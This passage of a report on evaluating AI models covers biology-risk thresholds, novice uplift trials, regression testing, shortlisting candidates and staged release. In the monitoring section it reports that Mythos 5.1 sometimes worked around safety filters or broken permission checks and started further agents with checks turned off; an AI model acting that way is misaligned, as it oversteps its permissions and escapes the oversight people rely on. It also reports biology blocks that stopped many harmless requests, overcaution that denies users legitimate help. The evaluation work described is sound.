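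The high score contributed to a decision to take precautions, although it did not prove that the model was dangerous. Using the score this way was reasonable because the test could no longer rule the danger out.

The decision on the second threshold depended on richer evidence, including exercises with experts and biological design tasks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold, because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion about that model.

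Expert exercises also produce disagreements. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it zero. The rules for acting on such results can also be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the second threshold either, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing it. Every recent Claude model passes VCT's explicit mark, but the exercises that carry more weight have no equally clear pass mark.

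Precautions based on uncertain evidence can block harmless uses of a model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company kept the blocks on riskier fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

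Two studies from February 2026 show how much results can differ between answering questions and doing physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On VCT, novices with models averaged 27.7%, and those with only the internet averaged 5.1%.

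Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers chose the models partly for their high scores on VCT and similar tests, and ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus.

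Four people with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group, which had no models, (6.6%) succeeded. The trial found no significant benefit from models, but with only nine successes it could easily have missed a benefit. The 95% interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The trial also provides no direct evidence about current models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial did not cover any later models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

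High scores on virology questions went with a large benefit on computer tasks but no clear benefit in laboratory work, so a developer can treat them as a reason to run a trial rather than as a replacement for it. Anthropic runs such trials, though it may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, reasoning that the result would probably not change its assessment. Skipping a trial is sensible if the new model resembles one that people have already tested.

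Official work is moving in the same direction. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do such things. New benchmarks are still appearing, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI intended to help US agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

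### Catching damage between versions

Cheap tests can be useful even if they don't predict how an agent will behave. A company that fine-tunes its model, or whose supplier releases a new version, can give the old and new versions the same questions and check whether the score drops. Software developers call this a regression test.

Comparing two versions of one model avoids some of the problems of comparing different models. Mistakes in the answer key and most clues in the wording affect both versions. A saturated test can still detect a loss, because a model that scored 93% has plenty of room to fall. If an update changes the outcome on 5% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, a full run has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about half a percentage point. *PACE* reports that most questions cost under 2 cents each, and at that price the run would cost less than $300.

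The shop can compare scores over time only if it keeps the questions, prompt and scoring method the same. Anthropic recently updated its version of VCT, and the scores changed although the models had not. Opus 5 went from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one could have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 had become worse.

A regression check also detects only the damage that its questions can reveal. In the fine-tuning experiments, for example, ARC scores showed almost none of the harm done by training on insecure code. A drop in the MMLU score is a good reason to stop an update and investigate, but the shop still has to repeat its behavior tests if the score holds steady.

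### Narrowing a long list

Testing every available model in the role can be expensive. Suppose a shop has 30 candidates and wants 600 test conversations with each. If a conversation costs as much as one of the bug-fixing tasks priced in *PACE*, about $1.19, the model fees alone are about $21,400. If the shop first gives each candidate 500 multiple-choice questions and then runs the test conversations with only five of them, it spends about $3,900.

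The saving is worthwhile only if the test seldom eliminates the best agent. If MMLU and agent success correlate at 0.8 across all models, as assumed earlier, a candidate 30 points behind another on MMLU has about a 4% chance of being the better agent, and one 5 points behind has about a 38% chance. The shop can therefore drop candidates far below the rest with little risk, but should not use the test to cut a list of leading models from ten to five.

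Patel and colleagues propose a test for shortlists of agents, and a shop could adapt this test. They would repeatedly split a set of tasks in two and count how often an agent in the top three on one part drops out of the top five on the other. If that happened in fewer than 10% of splits, they would accept that the instability hardly affects which agents a buyer should choose. To check whether MMLU works as a filter, a shop would compare agents' rankings on MMLU with their rankings on its own refund cases, including a few agents that the filter would have removed.

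Even a reliable filter for task success may leave the same share of badly behaved candidates among the five finalists as among the original 30, so the later trial has to test for bad behavior.

### Trials in the role and staged release

Testing an agent in its intended role takes more work than running a multiple-choice benchmark, because people have to write the cases, build a safe copy of the order system and read what the agent did. General agent tests can only partly replace such a trial. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks on which the rankings correlated at between 0.32 and 0.85, so an agent that does well on one may be mediocre on another. A shop can reduce the work by testing mainly the requests that cause trouble, since failures on tests such as *ShellBench* cluster in certain tasks.

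Rare violations remain a problem. If an agent breaks no rule in *n* independent conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that its true rate of violations is below roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 600 conversations with no observed violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 such conversations, or 6,000 if the reviewer notices only half of the violations. These figures also assume that the test customers behave like real ones.

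Staged release replaces the test customers with real ones, a few at a time. The shop might begin by having the agent draft refunds for staff to approve. It could then let the agent handle small refunds alone for 1% of customers, and increase that share while the results stay good. If the agent would have 50,000 conversations a month at full scale, it would have 500 a month at the 1% stage. Collecting 3,000 would then take six months, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to increase the share sooner.

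Monitoring real use can find behaviour that almost any trial would miss. Anthropic caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started further agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A trial of 1,000 completions would have had less than a 10% chance of including one.

Developers can also stage a release by choosing who gets access. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but requires organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards in those fields (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Approved organisations are probably more careful than the general public, so a good record with them is weaker evidence that a wider release would go well.

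The main drawback of staged release is that mistakes affect real people. A small first stage limits how many customers are harmed, but not how badly, for example if an agent leaks a customer's confidential records. A trial in the role should therefore come first, and the early stages should exclude actions that staff cannot reverse. Staged release also depends on noticing what goes wrong, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in a NIST report that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment are still nascent.

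A clean record applies only to the model version that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model after five months, a regression check can quickly show whether the new version has lost knowledge, but the shop's count of clean conversations restarts from zero.
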